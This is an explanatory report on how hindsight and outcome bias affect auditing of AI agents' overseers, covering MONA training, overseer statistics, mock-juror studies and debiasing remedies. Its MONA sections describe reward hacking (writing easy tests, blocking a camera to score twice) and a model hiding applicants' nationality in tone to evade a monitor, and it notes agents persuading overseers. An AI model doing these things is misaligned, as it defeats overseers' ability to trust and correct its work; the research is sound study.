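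News of a result differs from an expert's opinion in that it is usually true and may be relevant. But a judge that abandons its own findings because of one sentence might also give too much weight to a sentence such as "the site then went down for an hour". Brown and colleagues did not test this.

### Do language models show hindsight bias?

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases in management scenarios. Every model had a positive score for hindsight bias. The scores averaged 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1 and ranged from 0.12 for the smallest Llama model to 0.53 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A score usually equals the difference between a model's answers to two versions of a question, divided by the larger answer, so answers of 60% and 40% would give 0.33. Developers have since replaced most of these models,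 so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

Nakayashiki cites two other studies. In 2024, Almeida and colleagues repeated an experiment on hindsight and legal responsibility, and found much larger effects in language models than in people. In 2026, Matsuura and colleagues found that models' judgments about medical cases shifted when the models were given the complete timeline, including later events. Both studies resemble a real review more than a quiz about probabilities does, because they concern responsibility and professional records.

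The most detailed results for current models show the opposite. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. Models first estimated how likely each outcome was. In separate sessions, they learned that one outcome had occurred and had to ignore it and predict from the situation alone. The design is much like that of Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students corrected too little.

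GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the known outcome a lower probability than they had without knowing it. The decreases were small, though by Jhang's statistical limits they were at least 1.2 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.8 for Sonnet, and 0.3 and 2.4 for the two Gemini settings. He had planned to test for an increase, so he treats the decreases as descriptive.

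The instruction to ignore the outcome explains part of this pattern. Without it, estimates were 3.9 points higher for Sonnet and 0.9 points higher for Gemini's high setting. Jhang notes that the situations come from a public collection, which the models may have seen during training. No one was at fault for the events, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would judge a person or agent whose decision led to harm.

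A reviewer could also overcorrect, judging a failure less likely than it looked beforehand and so mistaking a careless action for a reasonable risk. A shift of two percentage points would rarely matter when the risk was 40%, but it would matter a great deal when the risk was 3%.

Jhang's main question was whether it helps to ask a model for several estimates instead of one. Averaging several guesses by the same person can improve accuracy, so he asked each model for five weighted estimates and took their weighted average. For Gemini's high setting, this raised the hindsight measure by about 4.5 points, in the direction of the usual bias.

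He also told models that an outcome had happened and asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's average error by 10.7 points and reduced Sonnet's by 4.2, so developers can't assume that asking a judge for several estimates will make it more accurate.

### Noise and bias in training

Developers can train agents by letting them try many actions and scoring each action with a numerical reward. Training then makes the actions with higher rewards more common. If the reward is based on the actual result, some good actions will get low rewards through bad luck. This noise shrinks as the number of trials grows.

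A change to the billing software gains 1.56 hours on average, but a single result is a poor guide to this average, because it is always either a saving of two hours or a loss of 20. The typical error in the average of n independent trials is

σ ÷ √n

where σ is the standard deviation of a single result, here about 3.1 hours. The typical error falls to 0.31 hours after 100 trials and 0.03 after 10,000. An agent trained on enough results would learn that such changes are worth making, even though some of them had failed.

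Averaging works less well when trials share the same luck. If a faulty server causes many trials to fail together, they provide little more information than one failure. When results have a correlation of ρ with each other, n trials are worth only

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 trials are worth about 10. Rare disasters also need very large samples. If an action causes serious harm once in 1,000 times, there is a 61% chance that 500 trials will contain no harm at all, and the action will look perfectly safe.

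When trials are scarce, developers can assess the choices themselves. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, argues that results are a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, for example that the decision-maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true odds. He instead measures how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility, which is like expected value but uses the agent's own probabilities and preferences. If U(a) is the expected utility of option a, the probability of choosing it is

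P(a) = e^(α × U(a)) ÷ the sum of e^(α × U) over all options

At α = 0, the agent chooses at random. With two options whose expected utilities differ by 1, an agent with α = 2 picks the better one 88% of the time. A high α shows that the agent acts consistently on its beliefs, but those beliefs may still be wrong. An agent that believed every file had a backup could have a high α and still delete the only copy of a file.

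People or model judges may also provide the rewards, and a grader who mistakes luck for skill adds an error that more trials don't remove. If σ is the standard deviation of a grade and b is the grader's average error, the typical error after n independent trials is

√(b² + σ² ÷ n)

The second term disappears as n grows, but b remains.

Suppose a grader takes every failed change to the billing software as proof of recklessness and grades it as a loss of 120 hours instead of 20. The average grade will approach 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 120, or −0.44. The agent will learn to leave the software alone, and more trials will reinforce that lesson. Simulating the results would also average out the luck, but it would not correct the grader's mistake.

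Some biases do less damage. A grader with hindsight bias might grade successful changes correctly at 1.56, but conclude after each failure that the risk had been 20% and grade the change −2.4. The average grade would be about 1.48. The error is permanent, but here it is too small to change what the agent learns. A grader who is equally harsh on every action may also do little harm, because training depends mainly on which actions score higher than others.

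These calculations leave out other problems that real training may add. But Mohammadi's study gives a small example of an error that repetition did not remove. He asked the step-checking judge for three verdicts on each run and took the majority, which tripled the cost without measurably improving accuracy. The majority missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases the judge had not flagged the run in any of its three verdicts.

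An agent that writes lessons may draw a rule from a single result, before it has enough results to average out luck. If the rule leads it to abandon the better tool, it will also stop collecting the results that could correct the mistake.

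## What happens when overseers of AI agents are audited by results?

Auditing overseers by results gives them a reason to refuse useful actions and can make a good overseer look worse than a poor one. Auditors who look only at failures also miss most unsound approvals, because most of those do no harm. These conclusions rest mainly on arithmetic. In the most closely related experiments, which were about doctors who use AI, mock jurors read about an injured patient. They usually judged the doctor more harshly for giving a treatment against an AI system's advice than for giving the same treatment when the AI had recommended it.

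### Rewarding an agent for a forecast

Overseers' judgments matter most when developers use them to train the agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), an action also gets credit for rewards that arrive many steps later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed rewarding each action for what an overseer expects it to achieve, whatever happens afterwards.

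MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because the training of each action takes account only of the reward for that action. The approval is far-sighted because the overseer considers how the action will affect the rest of the task. The two methods train an agent to maximize different sums:

Ordinary training: reward now + all expected later rewards

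MONA: reward now + the overseer's forecast of the action's later value

Suppose an overseer forecasts from the company's records that a change to the billing software will save 1.56 hours on average. Under MONA, the agent would receive a reward of 1.56 for making the change and would keep that reward even if the change later failed, so bad luck would not count against a sound action in training.

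Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for a different purpose, to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Some hacks take several steps. For example, an agent that writes its own tests for a program can first write easy tests, then write poor code that passes them. In one experiment, agents given ordinary training learned to do this. Agents trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests, but their programs did better on a separate set of tests.

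Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues bears more directly on auditing by results. A language model had to summarize a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

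Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It wrote reassuringly about a Welsh teacher who had almost no money left after expenses, and doubtfully about an English teacher with the same finances. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on applications, this model's decisions became much less accurate. The same change made no difference to a model trained with MONA.

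Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the forecast with a result. A second model, which was not being trained, read each summary and made the loan decision, and the score for that decision was used as the approval for the summary. The hidden signals came back because they led the second model to decisions that scored well. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when the agent carries it out.

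This makes the agent's performance depend heavily on the overseer's forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with ideal forecasts and perfect optimization, an agent trained with MONA will earn as much reward as possible. If the forecasts instead describe how well a particular expert would do after each action, the agent will earn at least as much as that expert. But the agent can't learn that an action is better than the overseer thinks. When AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, one of its moves looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who shared their first opinion would have given the move a low forecast, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Partly because of this limitation, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025. They intended it for much more capable systems, whose plans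 people might not understand.

### Why results look like the obvious test

Someone has to check the overseer's forecasts when an agent is trained on them, because the agent picks up the overseer's mistakes. If an overseer overrates quick fixes, training will make them more common, and no later failure will reduce the agent's reward for them. The agent also has an incentive to make its actions look better than they are, since persuading the overseer raises its reward.

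A forecast of 1.56 hours is a claim about an average, and no single change to the billing software could match it. Checking such forecasts against individual results is still tempting, because a forecast is a claim about the future, and results are hard to dispute and often arrive without anyone asking for them.

Auditing by results might also bring back the hacking that MONA prevents. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market, where traders bet on how well each loan summary will do. Traders who notice the hidden nationality will predict a high score, and the overseer will reward the summary without knowing what is wrong with it. An overseer whose job depends on matching results could start acting like those traders, favoring summaries with a certain tone because such summaries have done well before. Farquhar and colleagues did not test this, but it follows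 from their example.

### Looking only at failures

Suppose an overseer approved the agent's 1,000 actions from the earlier example, of which 900 were sound (2% fail) and 100 were unsound (20% fail). An auditor who reviews only the failures will, on average, examine 38 approvals, 18 of them sound, and miss the 80 unsound approvals that did no harm.

Failures are still a good place to look for unsound approvals. Of 38 files picked at random, only about four would contain one, compared with 20 of the 38 failures. But an auditor who judges all 1,000 approvals from the failures alone will overestimate how many were unsound, because the proportion is about 53% among the failures and 10% overall. An auditor with outcome bias will also find fault with some of the 18 sound approvals among the failures, and so overestimate the proportion even more.

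The 80 harmless cases matter more if the approvals are training the agent, because each approval rewarded an unsound action. Correcting only the 20 cases that failed leaves four-fifths of those rewards in place. The agent may then repeat the action, and it could be some time before anyone notices, because five repetitions, each with a 20% chance of failure, have a 33% chance of all going well.

### Comparing two overseers

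Suppose 2% of one overseer's approvals fail and 4% of another's do, because the second is less careful. An auditor who wants to know which is better compares their first 20 approvals. If failures are independent, the probability that an overseer with failure rate p has exactly k failures in n approvals is

P(k) = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The better overseer has a 67% chance of no failures, a 27% chance of one and a 6% chance of more. For the worse overseer, the chances are 44%, 37% and 19%. The better overseer will therefore have at least as many failures as the worse one about 57% of the time, with a 40% chance of a tie, usually at zero, and a 17% chance of having more.

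After 200 approvals each, the better overseer will still have at least as many failures about 15% of the time. To separate the two reliably, the auditor needs far more data. Statisticians often design a test to have a 5% risk of reporting a difference where there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of approvals needed from each overseer is then about

n = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

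For failure rates of 2% and 4%, this is 7.84 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or roughly 1,100. An overseer who approves 20 important actions a month would need almost five years to reach that number, and by then the company would probably be using a different agent. Telling apart lower failure rates, such as 0.1% and 0.2%, would take about 23,500 approvals per overseer.

An auditor who doesn't wait for enough data will single out overseers who were only unlucky. If 50 equally good overseers each make 20 approvals, and each approval has a 2% chance of failure, about three of them will have two or more failures by chance. A manager who investigates everyone with two or more failures will investigate those three, and may well find something in their files to object to.

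All of this assumes that the overseers receive similar proposals. A company might sensibly send its riskiest proposals to its most experienced overseer, whose approvals would then fail more often than her colleagues'. Collecting more data would only make the auditor more confident that she was the worst overseer, because her proposals would still be riskier.

### Refusing a good bet

Overseers who expect an audit by results may change what they approve. Suppose an agent proposes an action with a 95% chance of gaining the company 10 and a 5% chance of losing it 50. The expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50, or +7, so the overseer should approve it. But if auditors blame her for failures and give her no credit for successes, approving carries a 5% chance of blame and refusing carries none. If she cares only about the audit, she will refuse, however mild the blame.

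A little credit can change her mind. She will approve this action as long as the blame for a failure is less than 19 times the credit for a success, because she can expect 19 successes for every failure. In general, if the blame is k times the credit, she will approve an action only if its probability of success is above

k ÷ (1 + k)

For the company, losing 50 is five times as bad as gaining 10 is good, so the right threshold for approving actions with these stakes is a 5/6 chance of success, or about 83%. If blame is 30 times as heavy as credit, her threshold rises to 97%, and she refuses the action. If blame is only three times as heavy, her threshold falls to 75%, and she approves some actions that lose money on average, such as one with an 80% chance of success.

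The audit is unlikely to show what her caution cost the company, because a refused action usually leaves no result. Suppose two overseers each receive 100 proposals like this one. The one who approves them all will have about five failures and gain the company 700, while the one who refuses them all will have no failures and gain nothing, but will look better to an auditor who counts failures. In Baron and Hershey's experiments, students marked down a man for refusing a gamble that would have paid off, but only because they had read the outcome. An auditor might occasionally learn the outcome of a refused action too, for example if a colleague makes the change by hand.

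Defensive refusals would do lasting damage if the agent were trained on the overseer's forecasts. Her low forecasts would teach the agent to stop proposing the actions she refuses, leaving even less evidence that she was wrong.

A small experiment gives an idea of what an audit might miss, although its overseer was a statistical model rather than a person who might fear blame. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a simple game from Farquhar and colleagues' study. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and the game ends when a camera detects the box going in. If the agent blocks the camera, it can push in a second box and score twice. In data from the original study, an agent under ordinary training cheated this way 91.5% of the time. An agent trained with MONA on exact forecasts never cheated and played as intended 99.9% of the time.

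Heath replaced the exact forecasts with predictions from a simple model trained to tell intended play from cheating. In the best run, the agent again never cheated, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. An auditor who counted only cheating would have rated the two sources of approval equally good. Heath mostly ran each setting once and trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might have produced either better play or more cheating.

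### Doctors who overrule an AI

Like overseers of AI agents, doctors who use AI systems accept or reject a recommendation before they know the outcome. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied how potential jurors in the United States would judge these doctors.

Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. Her physician either followed the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. The treatment harmed her in all four versions. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning less liability. About a third of the 2,060 people who finished the survey failed comprehension questions. Tobia and colleagues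 excluded these people, but found similar results when they included them.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. The table gives the average ratings. (The published article prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

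| Dose and AI's advice | US adults, Tobia and colleagues | US adults, Tacconelli and colleagues | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

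In the first study, physicians were rated 1.22 points lower if the AI had advised against the dose they gave, whether that dose was standard or unusual. In the newer American sample, the difference was 0.42 points for both doses, about a third as large. The studies can't show whether the difference was smaller because people have become less impressed by AI.

The pattern was less regular among the Germans. German adults gave physicians almost no extra credit for following the AI's advice to give an unusual dose. German physicians were more lenient overall, but they rated a colleague 0.76 points lower for giving the unusual dose against the AI's advice. The difference for the standard dose was 0.24 points, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

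Overruling an AI looks especially bad when the AI turns out to have been right. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, in a case of bleeding in the brain, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved. Half did so when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

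Some of that increase may be fair. An AI's warning is a reason to look at a scan again, and a radiologist who ignores it is ignoring information that other radiologists never had. But how much a warning should count depends on how many false alarms the system gives. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, and an AI flags 18 of those and 98 of the others. Only 18 of its 116 flags, or 16%, are correct, so a radiologist who overrules a flag will usually be right, but jurors hear about a case in which the radiologist was wrong.

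Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told about the AI's errors. In the case where the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleeding, the proportion siding with the patient fell from half to one-third when jurors learned how often the AI wrongly clears a scan. Bernstein suggests that people may otherwise assume AI gets everything right.

How the radiologist used the AI also affected jurors' judgments. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a later experiment by the same research group, with nearly 300 mock jurors. An AI again flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.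 The decision and the injury were the same in both cases, but a second reading is a real precaution, so jurors had some reason to treat the cases differently.

In Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, raises the concern that fear of blame may discourage radiologists from disagreeing with an AI. That would also be defensive, but it would lead to more approvals instead of more refusals.

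None of these experiments measures outcome bias, because the patient came to harm in every version and participants never judged the same decision after a good result. The participants were judging doctors, so applying the findings to people who oversee AI agents is an inference.

A doctor who rejects an AI's recommendation still has to treat the patient or decide that no treatment is necessary, and the patient may get worse either way. But an overseer who refuses an agent's action often leaves nothing for anyone to complain about. Auditing by results may therefore push doctors towards agreeing with an AI and overseers towards refusing an agent's proposals.

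An overseer could end up in the doctor's position when doing nothing is visibly dangerous. If she refuses an agent's proposal to disconnect a server during a cyberattack and the attack spreads, reviewers may blame her for overruling a system that turned out to be right. The radiology cases are even closer to the situation of an overseer assisted by a second AI that warns of risky actions. If she approves an action despite a warning and it causes harm, the warning will be in the file. She can protect herself by refusing every action that the second AI flags, even if most of its warnings are false alarms.

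### Can overseers hide behind good reasons?

An audit that ignored results would be easier to fool, because a careless overseer can write a convincing file, just as an employee who skipped a safety check can. The agent can also supply persuasive reasons. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an agent could explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer scores it, but warn that this can make some reward hacking more likely. An auditor who later reads the explanation may be as convinced by it as the overseer was.

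The earlier figures support taking failures seriously. An auditor who knows nothing else about one of the 1,000 approvals should start with a 10% chance that it was unsound, then raise that to 53% if the action failed or lower it to about 8% if it succeeded. If the file contains only the overseer's own account, reading it should remove little of the suspicion raised by a failure.

Results are even more useful when there are many of them. Suppose an overseer forecasts that 2% of the actions she approves will fail, and 60 out of 1,000 do. If her forecasts were accurate, she would expect about 20 failures, and chance would rarely produce more than 30. Unless many of the failures had a common cause, such as a faulty server, she has been underestimating the risk, even if her reasons sound sensible. She may have been careless, or the agent may have misled her.

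Some researchers want results to play a larger part in training too. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing overseers a simulated outcome before they score an action. This is meant to stop agents from winning approval by telling people what they want to hear, which MONA doesn't prevent because such flattery takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues object that this feedback allows multi-step hacks, as in the loan experiment. They would prefer to keep outcomes out of the reward and find other ways to help overseers see through flattery. Their objection concerns the agent's reward, so it doesn't rule out comparing an overseer's past forecasts with what happened, provided the comparison doesn't teach her to reward whatever has worked before.

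Auditors would be wrong to ignore results, but this doesn't justify grading a single approval by how it turned out. An auditor who finds 60 failures in 1,000 approvals still can't tell which approvals were unsound without reading the files, including those of approvals that went well. Comparing forecasts with results also won't expose an overseer who refuses every action with a 95% chance of success, because the near-certainties she does approve will succeed about as often as she predicted.

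## Which remedies reduce these biases, and what do they cost?

The most reliable way to stop a result from influencing a grade is to have the reviewer grade the decision before learning the result. Warning reviewers about the bias usually does little, and asking them to imagine many other ways things could have gone can make hindsight bias worse. But hiding the result also deprives reviewers of evidence, because a bad result can be a sign of a bad decision. Psychologists have tested these remedies mostly in laboratories, so we can only infer that they would work in audits of AI overseers.

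### Warnings and instructions

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers about the bias and ask them to ignore the result. Fischhoff's students mostly failed to do this, and later attempts have seldom gone better. *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* (Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, 2012) cites studies in which warnings did not help, and one in which people remained biased after repeated tests with feedback. It also notes that Guilbault and colleagues found no significant benefit when they combined studies that had tried to reduce the bias. *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014) compares the problem to an optical illusion, because once people have connected the earlier events to the result, they can't stop seeing the connection, even if they know it is misleading.

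At least one study is an exception. In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), 52 novices and 49 forensic professionals rated the risk that an offender would commit another crime. The novices showed hindsight bias, and making them aware of it reduced it. The professionals showed no significant bias to reduce. But each of the three conditions had only about 17 novices, so the finding needs repeating.

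Instructions have a mixed record against outcome bias. Baron and Hershey reminded students to judge the quality of the thinking, but the students still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. A note about decision quality reduced the bias in some language models that were writing lessons for agents, but had no effect on others.

A warning takes only a minute to give. The main risk is that a company will then think it has dealt with the problem. Reviewers who take the warning seriously may also adjust too much, because it doesn't include how far to adjust.

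### Imagining a different result

If people become biased by building a story that leads to the known result, thinking of a story that leads to a different result should help. Wu and colleagues counted five studies that had tried this, on 18 questions in total. The bias fell significantly on 10 questions and rose significantly on 2.

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires*, offered an explanation for why listing alternative outcomes can fail to reduce bias. A person who tries to list many ways a war could have ended differently will soon run out of ideas. She may then conclude that few existed and that the actual ending was always likely.

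In a test of this, 79 students read Fischhoff's account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas. One group read no ending and estimated each side's chances of winning. The others read that one side had won, and some of them then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won. Everyone who had read an ending then estimated the probability they would have given the winner if they had not known the ending.

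| What students did | Average probability of the ending |
|---|---|
| Read no ending | 48% |
| Read the ending, made no list | 58% |
| Read the ending, listed two alternatives | 54% |
| Read the ending, tried to list ten alternatives | 68% |

Trying to list ten alternatives doubled the bias, from about 10 points to 20. Students in that group listed nearly nine on average, far more than anyone else, but they also found the task much harder. A later paper, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, further supports the explanation that this difficulty increased the bias. In that paper, people tried to list 12 ways a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have gone differently, and their bias increased unless they blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

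The evidence that a short list of alternatives helps is weak. Students who listed two alternatives gave estimates between those of students who weren't told the ending and those of students who knew it but made no list, and their estimates were not reliably different from either group's. Listing two alternatives might have removed most of the bias or done nothing.

Asking a reviewer to imagine one or two alternative outcomes takes little time and seems unlikely to do harm. For routine decisions, a company's records may work better than imagination. A reviewer of a failed change to the billing software doesn't have to invent ways it could have succeeded if she can read the records of 98 similar changes that did.

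### Comparing good and bad results

Showing reviewers a good and a bad result side by side, so that they can see what luck contributed, may not eliminate outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's students graded both endings of the same cases and still showed the bias.

Comparing people can also make the bias worse. Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the Outcome Bias*, asked people to judge someone with fair intentions whose action turned out badly, someone with selfish intentions whose action turned out well, or both together. Joint judgments depended more on results, although the researchers had expected them to depend less. Results are probably easier to compare than intentions. Drawing attention to intentions before people learned the results helped correct this.

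Baron and Hershey's pairs contained the same decision, so a reviewer who graded them differently could cite only the result as a reason. The people in the 2016 study differed in both intentions and results. An auditor using comparison should therefore match an approval that turned out badly with one that turned out well and had similar odds and checks, then ask the reviewer to justify any difference in grade. Finding a good match takes time, and for an unusual action there may not be one.

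### Showing what the decision-maker looked at

Wu and colleagues tried giving evaluators a record of where the original decision-makers had directed their attention. In their first experiment, 97 people watched very blurred photos become somewhat clearer and judged whether each one contained a person. Three groups of 20 evaluators then estimated how many of the 97 had said that each photo contained a person. One group saw the clear photo first, another read whether it contained a person, and the third did neither.

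Knowing the answer distorted these estimates. Among photos that had looked equally likely to contain a person, evaluators who had seen the clear versions gave estimates about 35 percentage points higher for photos that did contain one than for photos that did not. The gap was 18 points for evaluators who had only read the answer and 8 points for those who had been given neither. If the same is true of audits, a reviewer who watches a video of the damage will be more biased than one who reads a sentence about it.

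Eye-tracking in a second experiment suggested a reason. For photos with people, the bias was greater when evaluators and the original viewers had looked at different parts. So in a third experiment, Wu and colleagues showed 34 evaluators moving dots that marked where the original viewers had looked. For photos with people, these evaluators' bias fell from 6.7 points to 3.2. Among 37 evaluators who saw no dots, it fell from 7.9 to 6.3 with practice.

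This is weaker evidence than the paper's title implies, because the difference between those two reductions was not statistically significant. The dots improved the estimates' accuracy significantly more than practice alone (d = 0.66), but they had no significant benefit for photos without people. Wu and colleagues suggest that evaluators who merely suspect a bias will shift all their estimates, including some that were already right, while the dots help them judge which photos had been hard to read.

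For an overseer, the nearest equivalent would be a record of which logs and warnings she opened before approving an action. A reviewer could then see that the line about an outdated library was on the ninth page of a report she had no reason to open. Keeping this record means monitoring people at work, and overseers might open every page just to appear thorough.

### Grading before the result

In an outcome-blind review, the reviewer sees what was known at the time of the decision but not the outcome. Gordon describes such an exercise for trainee intelligence officers in Israel, where many people think the intelligence services should have foreseen the attack that began the Yom Kippur War in 1973. The trainees receive reports very similar to those available before the war, with enough details changed to disguise them, and estimate how likely an attack is. Year after year, they fail to predict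 one. Gordon heard about the exercise from colleagues who had served in the intelligence corps, so this evidence is anecdotal.

The flood experiment gives a better idea of how much difference blinding could make. The students who judged the precaution before any flood were in much the same position as a blind reviewer, and they were less than half as likely to favor it as the jurors were to find the city negligent.

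Blinding doesn't depend on willpower, but it fails if reviewers can guess the result, as they can when a company reviews only failures. It also requires somebody else to prepare the file, and it cannot correct other errors, such as the students' preference for a useless X-ray. More seriously, reviewers lose real evidence, which could add to the leniency that Peecher and Piercey found when the case for negligence was strong.

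Auditors can keep most of the benefit by revealing the result only after the reviewer has recorded a grade. The reviewer may then change the grade, but must name the new fact that justifies the change.

The decision-maker should also record the odds and reasons before acting, so that nobody has to reconstruct them later. Wu and colleagues cite a small 1987 experiment by Martin Davies in which people showed less hindsight bias when they could read notes of their earlier thoughts. Keeping a record takes time, and people who expect an audit may write it to protect themselves. Records are probably worth requiring only for actions that could do serious harm.

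Suppose the overseer of the billing software has a third option besides approving or refusing a change. She can have the agent test it on a copy of the software, which takes half an hour of staff time and finds half of all faults. The staff abandon any change that fails the test. An audit form for her approval might look like this:

| Entry | Who writes it, and when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Overseer, before approving | Approve now, refuse, or test on a copy first |
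| Stated probability | Overseer, before approving | 2% chance of failure, because 2 of the last 100 similar changes failed |
| Reasons | Overseer, before approving | Success saves 2 hours and failure costs 20, so the expected gain is 1.56 hours |
| What could have been checked | Reviewer, without the result | Testing first has an expected gain of only 1.26 hours |
| Grade | Reviewer, without the result | Sound |
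| Result | Audit office, after the grade | The change failed and took 20 hours to repair |
| Any change of grade | Reviewer, after the result | None, because the agent's logs contain no warning left out of the proposal |

The value of testing first is 0.98 × 2 − 0.01 × 20 − 0.5, or 1.26 hours. The test would halve the chance of a 20-hour loss, but at a risk of 2% this isn't worth the half hour it takes. Testing is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5%.

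The reviewer should therefore consider possible checks before learning the result. If news of the failure raised her estimate of the risk from 2% to 6%, she would conclude that the overseer should have ordered the test. Her criticism would appear to be about procedure but would be based entirely on hindsight.

The form should keep the original grade even if the reviewer changes it. An auditor could then compare the grades given before and after the result was known across many cases. If reviewers often lower grades after failures but can't name anything they have learned, the average drop is a measure of the company's outcome bias.

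### Model judges that already know

A company could give the same form to a model judge, but leaving the result out of the file may not keep it from the model. The result may be in its training data, or the model may find it through a search. Researchers who test how well language models predict events have the same problem, because they often use past events whose results are already public.

They usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

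Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether models can set aside what they learned in training. They told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, then asked them 477 questions about later events. Some of the answers had become public before the models' training data ended, and others only afterwards. If the models had followed the instruction, they should have done about equally well on both groups of questions, but the instruction removed only 48% of the difference in performance.

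The questions about later events might just have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data stopped earlier, scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on events neither model's training data covered.

Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable check. Models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned later events when told not to, but the difference in their scores was larger than for other models. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also warns that a model can use knowledge of the result without mentioning it.

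These findings seem to conflict with Jhang's, in which models slightly overcorrected when told to ignore a result. However, Jhang's instructions stated the result, and models may discount a statement in their instructions more easily than something they learned in training. The studies also used different models and questions.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, propose a more direct test. They give a model only a company's name, stock symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day, allowing "unknown" as an answer. The total probability the model gives to "up" and "down" measures its confidence in its recall. For the day in July 2020 when Kodak's shares soared after news of a government loan, Llama 3.3 gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. For dates after its training data ended, the total fell almost to zero. An auditor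 could similarly ask a judge what happened to a named system on a given date before showing it the file.

A private company's billing failure is unlikely to be in any model's training data. For incidents that reached the news, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends relying on a model's release date rather than its reported training cutoff, since its knowledge can extend months past that cutoff. An older model that doesn't know the outcome may be a weaker judge.

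Search is harder to control because date filters let later information through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used the date filters on Google and DuckDuckGo to search for pages from before each of about 390 forecasting questions opened. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some old pages had been updated, and others had links to newer stories beside the original article. On 93 questions with such leaks, a model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read the pages that leaked most.

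A search system with better controls can leak much less. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) estimated in *AIA Forecaster* that about 1.65% of their system's search results revealed later information, and that this barely affected its scores. The two studies' results are closer than they seem, because El Lahib and colleagues counted questions with at least one leak among roughly 100 pages. If 1.65% of pages leak independently, 100 pages have an 81% chance of containing a leak. Alur and colleagues also checked 502 search records by hand and found that their automatic detector missed 9 of the 25 leaks.

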